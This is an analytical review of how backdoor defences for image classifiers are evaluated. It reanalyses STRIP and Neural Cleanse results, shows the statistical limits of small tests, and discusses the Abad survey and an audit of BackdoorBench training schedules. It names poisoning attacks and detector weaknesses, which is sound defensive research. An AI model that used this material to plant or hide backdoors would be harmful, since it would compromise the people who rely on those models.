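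The paper does not explain the extra false alarms. A rule that rejects 5% of clean images at each end of the entropy range would produce them, although a trigger should only make entropy unusually low. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip* page describes a two-ended rule whose limits are the smallest and largest entropies among the clean samples. With n clean samples, a new clean image has about a 2 / (n + 1) chance of falling outside those limits. That is 2% for 100 samples and 0.1% for 2,000, so the false-positive rate depends on how much clean data the user has.

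Implementations called STRIP can differ even more. BackdoorMBTI is a framework that handles images, text and audio, and its tutorial *Adding New Defenses* has an example called STRIP that adds random noise to an image instead of blending it with other images. The example is teaching code, but anyone who copied it would be testing a different detector.

NEO's false-alarm rate was not 5% either. It was almost zero in five of the eight tests, but with Targeted Backdoor NEO flagged about two-thirds of the clean images. NEO did much better than STRIP against BadNets, with more detections and fewer false alarms. However, according to TrojanZoo's documentation, NEO assumes the defender knows the trigger's size, which STRIP does not need. A real defender would rarely know this, so the comparison favours NEO.

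### Why the original STRIP results were so different

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP against two triggers on CIFAR-10, and it missed none of the 2,000 triggered images at false-positive rates of 2%, 1% and 0.5%. For one trigger, the lowest entropy of any clean image was 0.029 and the highest entropy of any triggered image was below 0.00000001, so almost any threshold would have worked. STRIP did slightly worse on handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square, missing 1.85% of triggered images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

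The two papers differ in many settings. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether each difference could explain most of the gap for BadNets.

| Setting | Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Pang and colleagues, BadNets | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | About 93% | No. TrojanNN succeeded 99.9% of the time and STRIP caught 13% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% to 2% | 5% stated, about 10% implied | No. A looser limit should catch more |
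| Images blended with each input | 100 | 64 | Unlikely. Ten were enough on traffic signs |
| Test images | 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered | 100 pairs per model | No. The gap is too large to be chance |
| Network | Small, with 8 convolutional layers | ResNet18 | Unlikely alone. STRIP missed nothing on a 20-layer residual network |
| Trigger | One small pattern and one large | Square of 3 by 3 pixels | Possibly |
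| Training | 125 epochs | Clean model retrained for 50 epochs | Possibly |
| Blending weights | Not stated | 0.5 for each image | Possibly |

The blending weights are the most promising explanation for why STRIP detects some attacks and misses others. Pang and colleagues mix two images equally, which halves the strength of an opaque trigger. STRIP detects Latent Backdoor and IMC, which still work with faint triggers, but misses Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, which needs the exact trigger.

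Pang and colleagues found similar evidence with an adaptive attack, in which they retrained IMC models to classify images with faint triggers correctly while still assigning images with strong triggers to the attacker's target class. With a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, STRIP's detection rate fell by more than 85 percentage points. An ordinary BadNets model might behave the same way without this retraining, because it was trained with the trigger only at full strength.

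Gao and colleagues name the software function that blended their images but not the weights they gave it. If they added both images at full weight, the trigger would have kept its strength. They also tested triggers at 10% opacity, and STRIP missed only 0.10% of the images containing them at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Such a low miss rate would be surprising if blending had halved the opacity to 5%. Readers can check the weights in the public code.

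This evidence narrows the list of possible causes but does not establish one, because the papers differ in several settings at once. A simple way to narrow it further would be to blend images that carry the BadNets trigger with clean images in equal proportions, and count how many blends the model assigns to the target class. A low count would mean that the trigger does not survive blending, so STRIP has nothing to detect. If the model assigned nearly all the blends to the target class, the fault would more likely lie in how the code computes or compares entropies.

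### A mean anomaly index is not a detection rate

For model-level detectors, Pang and colleagues report the anomaly index of the target class, averaged over ten models. Neural Cleanse has a mean index of 3.08 for BadNets, 2.12 for Latent Backdoor and 1.66 for IMC. With a cut-off of 2, the mean index is high enough for detection for the first two attacks but not for IMC. These means don't show how often the index exceeds 2, which a defender needs to know because they inspect one model at a time.

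The paper gives a spread of 0.20 for Latent Backdoor, which is presumably the standard deviation across the ten models. Neural Cleanse would detect all ten if nine scored 2.05 and one scored 2.72, but only three if seven scored 1.99 and three scored 2.43. Both sets of scores have the reported mean and spread.

The next table gives the minimum and maximum number of detections possible in ten models for each reported mean and spread. It also gives an estimated detection rate, assuming the indices follow a normal distribution. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse.

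| Detector and attack | Mean index | Spread | Possible detections in 10 | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, BadNets | 3.08 | 0.65 | 8 to 10 | 95% |
| Neural Cleanse, Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 0.20 | 3 to 10 | 73% |
| Neural Cleanse, IMC | 1.66 | 0.25 | 0 to 3 | 9% |
| Neural Cleanse, Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.67 | 0.51 | 7 to 10 | 91% |
| TABOR, Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.44 | 0.22 | 8 to 10 | 98% |
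| TABOR, Latent Backdoor | 2.01 | 0.63 | 1 to 9 | 51% |
| TABOR, IMC | 1.89 | 0.19 | 0 to 7 | 28% |

A detector with a higher mean index can still have a lower detection rate. Against Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, Neural Cleanse has a higher mean index than TABOR, but its scores vary more, so it probably misses more models. Reporting how many of the ten models scored above 2 would have shown whether it does.

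The scale of the index is also uncertain. The paper's printed definition leaves out the constant of about 1.48. If the reported values leave it out too, they need to be divided by it, and Neural Cleanse's mean would then be 2.08 for BadNets and below 2 for every other attack.

### The missing clean models

According to its caption, this table of results covers both clean and backdoored models, but it has columns only for the eight attacks. Pang and colleagues explain that they would score a clean model by the largest index of any class, but they do not give the scores. The published results therefore contain no false-positive rate for any of the five model-level detectors.

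Nobody can say which detector is best without knowing how often each one flags clean models. ABS looks for neurons that push the model towards one class. Pang and colleagues call it highly effective because its mean indices run from 2.88 to 15.55, but it would be much less useful if it also gave clean models high scores. DeepInspect never had a mean above 0.76 and would catch almost nothing at a cut-off of 2. But if its scores for clean models were reliably below 0.1, a lower cut-off could make it a good detector for most of these attacks.

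A clean model's score from another paper cannot replace the missing one. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a largest Neural Cleanse index of 1.32 for a clean CIFAR-10 model, and 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored ones. The clean model therefore looked more suspicious than one of the backdoored models. IMC's mean of 1.66 in TrojanZoo is higher than 1.32, but the setups differ and the 1.32 comes from a single clean model.

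The cut-off of 2 does not guarantee a low false-positive rate either. Neural Cleanse checks every class, and if clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall far enough below the median to look suspicious. The chance that at least one class in a clean model looks suspicious would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%, with ten classes and about 63% with 43 classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) misreads the statistics when it states that a model scoring above 2 is more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. That probability also depends on how common backdoors are among the models a defender inspects.

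Real mask sizes may not follow a normal distribution, and all of Wang and colleagues' clean models, including one with 43 classes, stayed below 2. But some clean models contain small natural shortcuts to a class. *Pick your Poison* gives an example in which Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger for CIFAR-10 that looked like an aeroplane, and the model predicted "airplane". The paper attributes such errors to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images without any poisoning, and proposes a calibrated version of the search to correct for them.

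Setting the cut-off from clean models is safest. A tester with 100 clean models can choose the value that only five exceed, for a false-positive rate of about 5%. With ten clean models, the lowest nonzero rate the tester can measure is 10%.

Detectors can also be compared without a single cut-off. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary and instead reports ROC-AUC, computed from the largest index of each model. A defender still has to choose a cut-off before using the detector.

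The same paper separates detecting a backdoored model from identifying its target class, two tasks that testers easily confuse. In 7 of its 36 attack settings, Neural Cleanse ranked models fairly well, with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, but failed to identify the real target class. Under TrojanZoo's rule, which counts only the target class's index when the model is backdoored, this result would be a failure. A user who only wants to reject suspicious models would consider it a partial success, and should use the largest index for both clean and backdoored models.

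*Poison-then-Hide* ranks the classes within one model by mask size and treats the smallest masks as the most suspicious. This ranking alone cannot show that the model has a backdoor, because every model has a smallest mask, including a clean one.

### What recovered triggers add

Pang and colleagues also compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones. The overlap in this table is the mask Jaccard similarity.

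| Attack | Neural Cleanse: mean index | Neural Cleanse: overlap | ABS: mean index | ABS: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 0.55 | 3.02 | 0.42 |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 | 0.70 | 4.16 | 0.55 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 2.48 | 0.89 | 4.10 | 0.70 |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 0.21 | 2.88 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 2.67 | 0.42 | 8.45 | 0.31 |
| IMC | 1.66 | 0.13 | 3.15 | 0.31 |

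A detector can report a high index without recovering the right pixels. Neural Cleanse had a lower index for Reflection Backdoor than for BadNets, but recovered the trigger's position more accurately. ABS had a higher index than Neural Cleanse for five of these six attacks, but its recovered trigger overlapped more with the real one only for Latent Backdoor and IMC. Pang and colleagues suggest that ABS relies on the single most abnormal neuron, while the trigger may involve several. Overlap matters more than the index to a defender who plans to use the recovered trigger to repair the model.

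The size of a recovered mask can depend more on the detector's settings than on the trigger. The planted triggers covered nine pixels, but ABS, whose default maximum trigger size was 16, recovered masks with sizes between 16.00 and 17.91 for every attack.

The overlap figures for Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS also need caution, because each probably comes from a single model. All 20 values match the fraction k / (17 − k) for some whole number k, which is the similarity between nine original pixels and eight recovered ones that share k pixels. For example, k = 6 gives 0.55 and k = 8 gives 0.89. An average over ten different models would rarely match one of these fractions.

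The comparison also seems to have used only the strongest pixels of each mask, although the published definition counts every nonzero pixel. For ABS on Reflection Backdoor, the paper reports a mask size of 17.60 and a similarity of 0.70. A mask of that size must cover at least 18 pixels if no pixel counts for more than 1, so its similarity to a nine-pixel trigger could be at most 9/18, or 0.5. If eight pixels of each mask were compared with the trigger, the difference between Neural Cleanse's 0.55 and ABS's 0.42 on BadNets is one overlapping pixel.

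It is unclear which models Pang and colleagues' recovery figures describe. The researchers say they measured recovery on successfully detected models, but they also give results for DeepInspect, whose mean index was always far below 2, and for Neural Cleanse on Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, where the index was 0.04.

### What ten models can establish

If a detector catches nine out of ten backdoored models, its true detection rate, the share it would catch in a very large number of similar models, could be well below 90%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 55.5% to 99.7%. Nine or more detections would occur in 2.5% of such tests if the true rate were at the lower limit, and nine or fewer would occur in 2.5% if it were at the upper limit.

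| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 7 detections in 10 backdoored models | 35% to 93% |
| 9 detections in 10 | 56% to 99.7% |
| 10 detections in 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 90 detections in 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 0 false alarms in 10 clean models | 0% to 31% |
| 0 false alarms in 100 | 0% to 3.6% |

With ten models, a tester can distinguish a detector that almost always works from one that almost never does, but cannot distinguish a 70% detection rate from a 90% one or show that false alarms are rare. To bring the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate below 5%, the tester needs at least 72 clean models with no false alarms.

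Testing two detectors on the same models makes the comparison more precise, because only the models on which they disagree matter. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that five disagreements all favour the same detector would then be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, and for six it would be about 3%. To meet the usual 5% standard, one detector must therefore catch at least six models that the other misses, even if the other catches none that it misses, so scores of nine and seven out of ten are too close to qualify.

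Testing more images does not make up for testing too few models. STRIP's mean detection rate for Latent Backdoor was 91% over 1,000 pairs of images, with a spread of 20 points. Nine models at about 98% and one at 31% would produce these figures. A user whose model resembled the one at 31% would be poorly protected, and testing another thousand images on the other nine would not reveal the problem.

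Repeated runs also need to use different models. Rerunning a detector with new seeds on one backdoored model measures only the detector's randomness. Retraining the model for each run also captures the randomness of the attack, which a defender cannot control. The resulting confidence interval still applies only to models made by the same procedure, and TrojAI's detectors often failed on models from another round.

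### A test of 2,798 runs with default settings

In November 2025 Abad and colleagues published the broadest survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, together with their own experiments. The survey covers 183 papers, 181 of them from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. The team added the other two, on STRIP and fine-pruning, because researchers often use those methods as baselines.

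About 80% of the papers came with code, but only about 5% reported running time. Just over 73% tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. According to the survey's introduction, researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, but by the survey's count, 58% of the papers did. The count is better evidence than the introduction, though it doesn't measure how strong those attacks were.

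Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences against five attacks, using four networks and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data, and also ran the defences without an attack. Every defence used the default settings in its official code. They completed 2,798 runs, not counting time-outs or the detectors Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

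The dataset had a larger effect than any other condition. The table gives average results at a poisoning rate of 1%. Metasift is meant to pick out a clean part of the training data, while NAD (neural attention distillation) repairs a trained model. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. With PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
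|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 64.8% | No result | No result |

Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, but it made models almost useless on CIFAR-100. NAD worked well on CIFAR-100 but made models almost useless on ImageNet, where its attack success rate was 50% even when there was no backdoor. Attack success rate is meaningless for a model that no longer works. A model that gives every image the same label scores either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that label is the target class, and a mixture of such models could average 50%.

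Results also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121, with a clean accuracy of about 63%. On ViT-B/16, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, attack success was still about 51%.

Narcissus, a clean-label attack that Abad and colleagues describe as using a different trigger for each sample, was especially hard to remove. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced the attack success of simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping 60% to 70% clean accuracy. Against Narcissus, the most usable result came from Trap and Replace, which left attack success at 22% and clean accuracy at 53%. A defence that worked against hard attacks could fail against easier ones, as BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time after a defence that clusters the training data.

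Abad and colleagues conclude that defences become less robust as the poisoning rate rises, but not all their averages fit this. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate against Metasift rose steadily from 8.3% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68.3% at the highest, while the average against PDB fell from 34.3% to 20.7%. The fall may be due to differences in which attacks were averaged at each rate. Narcissus is a clean-label attack and cannot reach a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5% and 20% probably leave out one of the hardest attacks. A fair comparison of poisoning rates would use the same attacks at every rate.

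Some of the attacks were weak even without a defence. On MNIST and ImageNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger, had average success rates below 6%. On CIFAR-100, WaNet averaged only 34% to 48%, so a defence that leaves it with a success rate of 40% may have achieved nothing. Abad and colleagues publish these baselines and omit some results where the attack failed, but anyone who reads only the charts of defended models could credit a defence for an attack that was already weak.

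Abad and colleagues tested detectors on a much smaller scale. They poisoned ten models, apparently for each combination of conditions, and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse and two newer methods, Unicorn and BAN. The detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor on several networks when those attacks worked, but missed Narcissus. They did slightly better on ResNet18 than on other networks. Ten models are enough to show a difference between BadNets and Narcissus if it is nearly all or nothing, but too few to show a slight advantage for one network. The description of this test mentions no clean models, which is also a gap in TrojanZoo's results.

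To measure the effect of chance, Abad and colleagues ran one condition ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. The main experiments cover about 3,000 combinations of conditions in 2,798 runs, an average of about one run each. Averages over many combinations are therefore more reliable than any single result, and a small difference between two defences in one condition may be due to chance.

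### Tuning effort and computing time

Default settings prevent a researcher from tuning a favourite method and neglecting its rivals. They also suit the case of a defender who has no known backdoor to tune against. Abad and colleagues consider them the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that their tests probably underestimated several defences. Metasift's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 12.6% even without an attack. A defender could notice this and try to correct it, so the result is better evidence about Metasift's default settings than about the method.

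Using default settings can also be unfair, because inventors choose them on particular datasets and networks, so a test on similar data favours their method. It is fairer for the tester to try the same number of settings for every detector, say 20, on models that are not in the final test, and then pick the best setting by a rule fixed in advance. These trial models should contain different backdoors from the test models, because a real defender cannot tune a detector on the attack it will face.

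Running time can decide whether a method is usable. Pang and colleagues call the overhead of most defences marginal, but on their graphics card STRIP took 0.18 seconds per input and NEO took 7.7 seconds, which would be far too slow for a car that has to read road signs. Using different hardware and a small network, Gao and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds for STRIP with ten blends and 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. In tests by Abad and colleagues, PDB and two other defences did not always finish within ten hours. A comparison should count such time-outs as results, because leaving them out makes slow methods look better.

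The 2,798 runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, so running everything ten times would take nearly five years on the same equipment. A smaller comparison is more practical. At the speeds Pang and colleagues reported, running all five of TrojanZoo's model-level detectors on 80 backdoored and 80 clean models would take about 15 days on one graphics card, plus the time to train the models. A group without that much computing time could test fewer attacks or drop the slowest detector, TABOR, which accounts for half the time, and still keep enough clean models to measure false alarms.

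## When a shared default setting is wrong: the BackdoorBench training schedules

Default settings treat all defences alike, which is why Abad and colleagues used them throughout. The attacks in a shared framework also have default settings, and a mistake in one affects every defence tested on the resulting models. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found such a mistake in BackdoorBench. The default settings for three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, produce undertrained victim models, so some defences seem to improve clean accuracy while removing the backdoor.

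### A learning-rate cut that comes too late

After each batch of images, a training program computes how to change the network's weights to reduce the loss, and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. A high rate gives fast progress at first, but each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep overshooting the best values. Most programs therefore use learning-rate decay, which means lowering the rate as training goes on so that the weights can settle.

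BackdoorBench's basic configuration trains victim models for 100 epochs with a cosine schedule. With a starting rate of 0.01, the rate at epoch e is:

rate = 0.005 × (1 + cos(πe / 100))

The learning rate falls to 0.005 halfway through training and almost to zero by the end. WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware instead use a step schedule, which divides the rate by ten at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Their training also stops after 100 epochs, so the rate never falls, because the first cut would take effect in epoch 101.

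These milestones come from the attacks' inventors, whose code trains for 1,000 epochs for WaNet and BPP and 600 for Input-Aware, mostly at reduced learning rates. BackdoorBench's developers shortened the training but kept the milestones. They avoided this problem for LIRA, another attack that controls training. *LIRA* (2021) lists the same four milestones, but BackdoorBench's version first cuts the learning rate at epoch 50.

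The undertrained models stand out on the public leaderboard for their low clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues looked at 31 combinations of network, CIFAR dataset and poisoning rate (up to 5%). In 30 of them, these three attacks had the three lowest clean accuracies. The average gap to the other attacks ranged from 2.1 points for a small network on CIFAR-10 to 10.0 points for a transformer on CIFAR-100.

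Like TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench measures the harm a defence does to the victim model by how much clean accuracy the model loses. Fine-tuning gives an undertrained model more training, so its accuracy rises and the measured loss is negative. A reader could easily mistake this for an improvement caused by removing the backdoor.

### The never-poisoned twin

WaNet also differs from BadNets in its trigger and training procedure, so a low starting accuracy does not prove that the schedule causes the gain. To isolate the cause, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each victim model with the same attack code, settings, schedule and random seed, but without poisoned data. They then applied the same defence to both models. The twin has no backdoor, so any change in its accuracy comes from the defence's general effect on models.

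They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of the container that a scale subtracts:

tare = twin's clean accuracy before the defence − twin's clean accuracy after it

The tare is positive if the defence lowers a clean model's accuracy and negative if it raises it. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of WaNet's twins from 91.50% to 93.49%, a tare of −1.99 points.

BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins had ten poisoned images among their 50,000 training images. Xu and colleagues used a twin as a control only if its attack success rate was below 5%. They later bypassed the restriction and trained 15 twins with no poisoned images, which changed the average tares by at most 0.35 points. With Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, ten poisoned images produced attack success rates of 11% to 16%, so Xu and colleagues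 used a single poisoned image instead. They never obtained a usable twin for Input-Aware.

Even with a shared seed, a victim and its twin differ in more than the backdoor. For BadNets, the correlation between the starting accuracies of victims and their twins was −0.27, so victims that were more accurate than average did not tend to have twins that were too. Comparing a victim with its twin controls for the training recipe but not for chance, so a tester still needs several pairs.

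### Swapping the schedules

In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues gave WaNet the cosine schedule and BadNets the step schedule, and changed nothing else. They trained 11 twins on CIFAR-10 for each of the four combinations of attack and schedule, and applied fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD to each. The table shows the average tares in percentage points.

| Attack and schedule | Twin's accuracy before defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Mean tare |
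|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, step (default) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 |
| WaNet, cosine | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| BadNets, cosine (default) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| BadNets, step | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 |

Whether accuracy rises or falls after fine-tuning depends on the training schedule, not the attack. This holds for all 12 averages, whose 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, and for 131 of the 132 individual results. The exception is a BadNets twin whose accuracy rose by 0.03 points.

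The choice of schedule also affected the poisoned WaNet models. With the default schedule, the three defences appeared to raise these models' clean accuracy by an average of 3.07 points. With the cosine schedule, the average gain was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

A wrong schedule can also make an attack look less reliable or a defence less effective. WaNet reached an attack success rate of 90% in only 8 of 11 training runs with its default schedule, but in all 11 with the cosine schedule. For BadNets, the three defences reduced attack success to 5% or less in only 15 of 33 tests with the step schedule, but in all 33 with the cosine schedule.

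Xu and colleagues found the same reversal with BPP, where the mean tare went from −2.01 to +0.87. They also reproduced it in BackdoorBox, whose WaNet example normally trains for 200 epochs and cuts the learning rate at epochs 150 and 180. When they stopped training at 100 epochs without moving the cuts, the twins reached 82.83% accuracy, compared with 91.44% when the cuts came at epochs 50 and 75. Fine-tuning then raised the lower accuracy by 6.10 points but had almost no effect on the twins trained with the earlier cuts. Pruning without further training lowered accuracy under both schedules, as expected if the gain comes from extra training.

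The missing learning-rate decay does not explain the whole gain, though. Xu and colleagues first thought that fine-tuning just completed this decay. They then tracked WaNet's default twins through fine-tuning and found that accuracy rose by 2.01 points, including 1.52 points in the first five epochs, when the learning rate was still close to 0.01. The later decay therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the gain. The defence also uses larger batches and a small clean subset of the data, but the experiment did not separate these effects.

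The attack command in TrojanZoo's quick-start guide also trains without decay unless the user turns on a schedule. Xu and colleagues did not test how this affects TrojanZoo's results. Some of the loss in clean accuracy in the quick-start run may be due to the retraining rather than the backdoor. A user can check by retraining the same clean model in the same way without poisoned images.

### How the rating turns a gain into zero

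BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines removal and cost in one number:

DER = ½ × [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1]

ΔA is the fall in attack success rate and ΔQ is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. The expression max(0, …) replaces a negative value with zero. A defence that changes neither rate scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to zero without lowering clean accuracy scores 1.

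Suppose a defence lowers attack success from 97% to 1% and raises clean accuracy from 90.0% to 93.1%. Then ΔA is 0.96 and ΔQ is −0.031, which the formula treats as zero:

DER = ½ × (0.96 − 0 + 1) = 0.98

A defence that removed the backdoor equally well but left accuracy at 90.0% would also score 0.98. The rating therefore doesn't reflect the rise in accuracy, which could have alerted a reader that the victim model was undertrained.

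Allowing negative values would make matters worse, because the same defence would score ½ × (0.96 + 0.031 + 1) = 0.9955 and get credit for the attack's poor training. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the repaired model with a clean model trained on the basic cosine schedule. If that model had an accuracy of 93.7%, the loss would be 0.6 points and the rating would be ½ × (0.96 − 0.006 + 1) = 0.977.

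They calculated how often the formula hides a gain on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, using five defences at a poisoning rate of 10%. It did so in 13 of 15 cases for the three undertrained attacks and in none of 25 for five attacks with normal starting accuracy. But poisoning can also be the cause. In their own tests, SIG's poisoning alone lowered the victim's accuracy to 84.58%, and fine-tuning then raised it by 6.16 points. A hidden gain is therefore a reason to investigate the victim, but it doesn't show what is wrong with it.

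### What the tare adds to a reported cost

The tare is also useful when the schedule is correct. The next table compares it with the reported cost for six defences under the default schedules. SAU and I-BAU retrain the model to resist harmful changes to its inputs, and ANP removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances. The reported costs for WaNet cover only the eight runs where the attack worked.

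| Defence | BadNets: reported cost | BadNets: tare | WaNet: reported cost | WaNet: tare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.01 | +0.13 | −3.14 | −1.99 |
| NAD | +2.10 | +0.33 | −2.92 | −1.85 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | +1.05 | −3.15 | −1.68 |
| SAU | +1.39 | +2.70 | −1.68 | −0.15 |
| I-BAU | +3.85 | +5.70 | −0.96 | +0.23 |
| ANP | +6.50 | +2.49 | +5.15 | +1.78 |

A defender who does not know whether a model has a backdoor needs both figures. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is:

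expected cost = (1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

On the BadNets victims, SAU loses fewer points than NAD (1.39 against 2.10). But if only one model in ten has a backdoor, SAU loses 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39 = 2.57 points on average, and NAD loses 0.51. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals for BadNets, but none held up statistically for WaNet or Blended, so these results don't establish a general ranking.

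Subtracting the tare from the reported accuracy loss does not give the loss caused by removing the backdoor. For fine-tuning on BadNets, the subtraction gives 0.88 points, but the repaired victims were 2.94 points less accurate than the repaired twins because they had started 2.06 points lower. The experiment cannot show how much of that initial gap should be attributed to removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore publish the tare beside the reported loss, which they leave unchanged.

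### How far the fault spread

Xu and colleagues collected 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench. They read in full the 48 they could obtain that propose a defence against existing backdoors. Thirteen reused the benchmark's victim models. In at least seven, the results tables show standard defences gaining about two points on WaNet and Input-Aware, but the papers don't comment on the gain. None of the 48 mentions that the victim models are undertrained.

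In two papers, the claim that a defence does not reduce accuracy depends on the affected results. One is *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues. Its defence, TSBD, resets weights that seem to carry the backdoor and then fine-tunes the damaged model. Over eight attacks, average clean accuracy rose from 91.34% before TSBD to 91.70% after it. Without the affected results, those for WaNet and Input-Aware, the average fell from 91.46% to 91.21%.

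Xu and colleagues also ran TSBD's released code on their own WaNet models. With the default schedule, TSBD raised the victims' accuracy by 2.90 points and the twins' by 1.11. With the cosine schedule, it lowered the victims' accuracy by 0.43 points, which could be chance, and the twins' by 2.59. TSBD can still remove the backdoor, but the test does not support the claim that it does so without loss of accuracy.

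The other claim concerns CGD, a defence that Binyan Xu and colleagues published in 2025. CGD uses a separate image-text model to identify suspicious training images, then fine-tunes the victim on the rest. Xu and colleagues reported a 3.4-point gain on WaNet. In the new tests, CGD gained 3.69 points on the default victims and 2.43 on their twins, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on a backdoor. With the cosine schedule, the victims still gained 1.00 point, though the confidence interval just includes zero. These results cast more doubt on the explanation for the gain than on the gain itself.

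A third case is less certain. PDB, in which the defender plants a harmless backdoor, raised average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet only because of gains of 11.9 points against WaNet and 10.2 against BPP. Xu and colleagues did not repeat that test with another schedule. The default schedule does cut the learning rate once on that dataset, so the CIFAR-10 results cannot establish what caused the gains.

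The number of affected papers is also uncertain because one person classified all 48, with no second reader. Xu and colleagues could not obtain another 11 papers. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, and they provide the raw data and code on request. They wrote down their predictions before the new experiments, but kept them in their own files rather than a public registry. They do report the predictions that failed, including several about how closely a defence returns different models to the same accuracy.

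### What remains valid

The fault matters little for only ranking defences against WaNet. All the defences start from the same victim model, so its low starting accuracy affects their reported accuracy losses equally. When Xu and colleagues retrained WaNet with the cosine schedule and tested eight defences, only 3 of the 28 pairs of defences changed order in the DER ranking, and none of those three pairs had shown a clear difference on the original victims.

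Rankings may not be this stable for other attacks, because a wrong schedule can change a ranking when it affects how well defences work. When BadNets was trained with the step schedule, fine-tuning fell from third place to last because it often failed to remove the backdoor. BackdoorBench trains BadNets with the cosine schedule, so its published BadNets ranking is unaffected.

BackdoorBench's developers had also partly disclosed the schedules. Their 2022 paper exempts attacks that control training from the cosine schedule and lists the milestones for WaNet and Input-Aware. Wu and colleagues put all three attacks in that category. Attackers who control training can choose any schedule, and a defender who received such an undertrained model would gain accuracy by fine-tuning it. The reported gain is therefore correct for that model, but it is misleading to attribute it to removing the backdoor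 or to compare it with results for fully trained models.

The exemption is still a weak defence of the setting, because an attacker wants the model to perform well on clean images and the inventors' own training runs include the learning-rate cuts. Readers of the disclosure also had to notice that the first milestone fell at the end of training.

### One fault, many papers and one repair

The July 2025 version of the code that Xu and colleagues examined still contained the schedules. The extended paper by Wu and colleagues appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* a month later. According to BackdoorBench's project page, configuration files supply any setting that the user's command omits, as in TrojanZoo, so someone who runs WaNet without specifying a schedule gets the step schedule.

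Sharing models spread the fault, but it also made the fault possible to trace, because the 13 papers that reused BackdoorBench's victim models report starting accuracies that match the leaderboard to two decimal places. If each group had written its own version of WaNet, some would probably have trained it properly, but an auditor would have had to examine every implementation to find the ones trained badly.

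To fix WaNet and BPP, a user only has to delete the lines that set the step schedule, so that the attacks use the basic cosine schedule. Input-Aware has no cosine option in its code, so Xu and colleagues moved its learning-rate cuts to epochs 30, 60 and 90, which raised the victims' average accuracy from 91.21% to 93.09%. Correcting the files does not change the models that people have already downloaded or the results on the leaderboard, so someone has to retrain the victims and run the defences again.

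BackdoorBench's developers have published no known reply or fix. A later version of the code may have changed the three schedules, so it is worth checking them directly after downloading it.

The audit found two other defaults that can mislead. One is that BackdoorBench's training program builds its cosine schedule for 100 epochs even when the user asks for fewer. Someone who shortens fine-tuning to 20 epochs repeats the earlier mistake, because they get only the first fifth of the schedule and the learning rate is still 0.00914 at the end.

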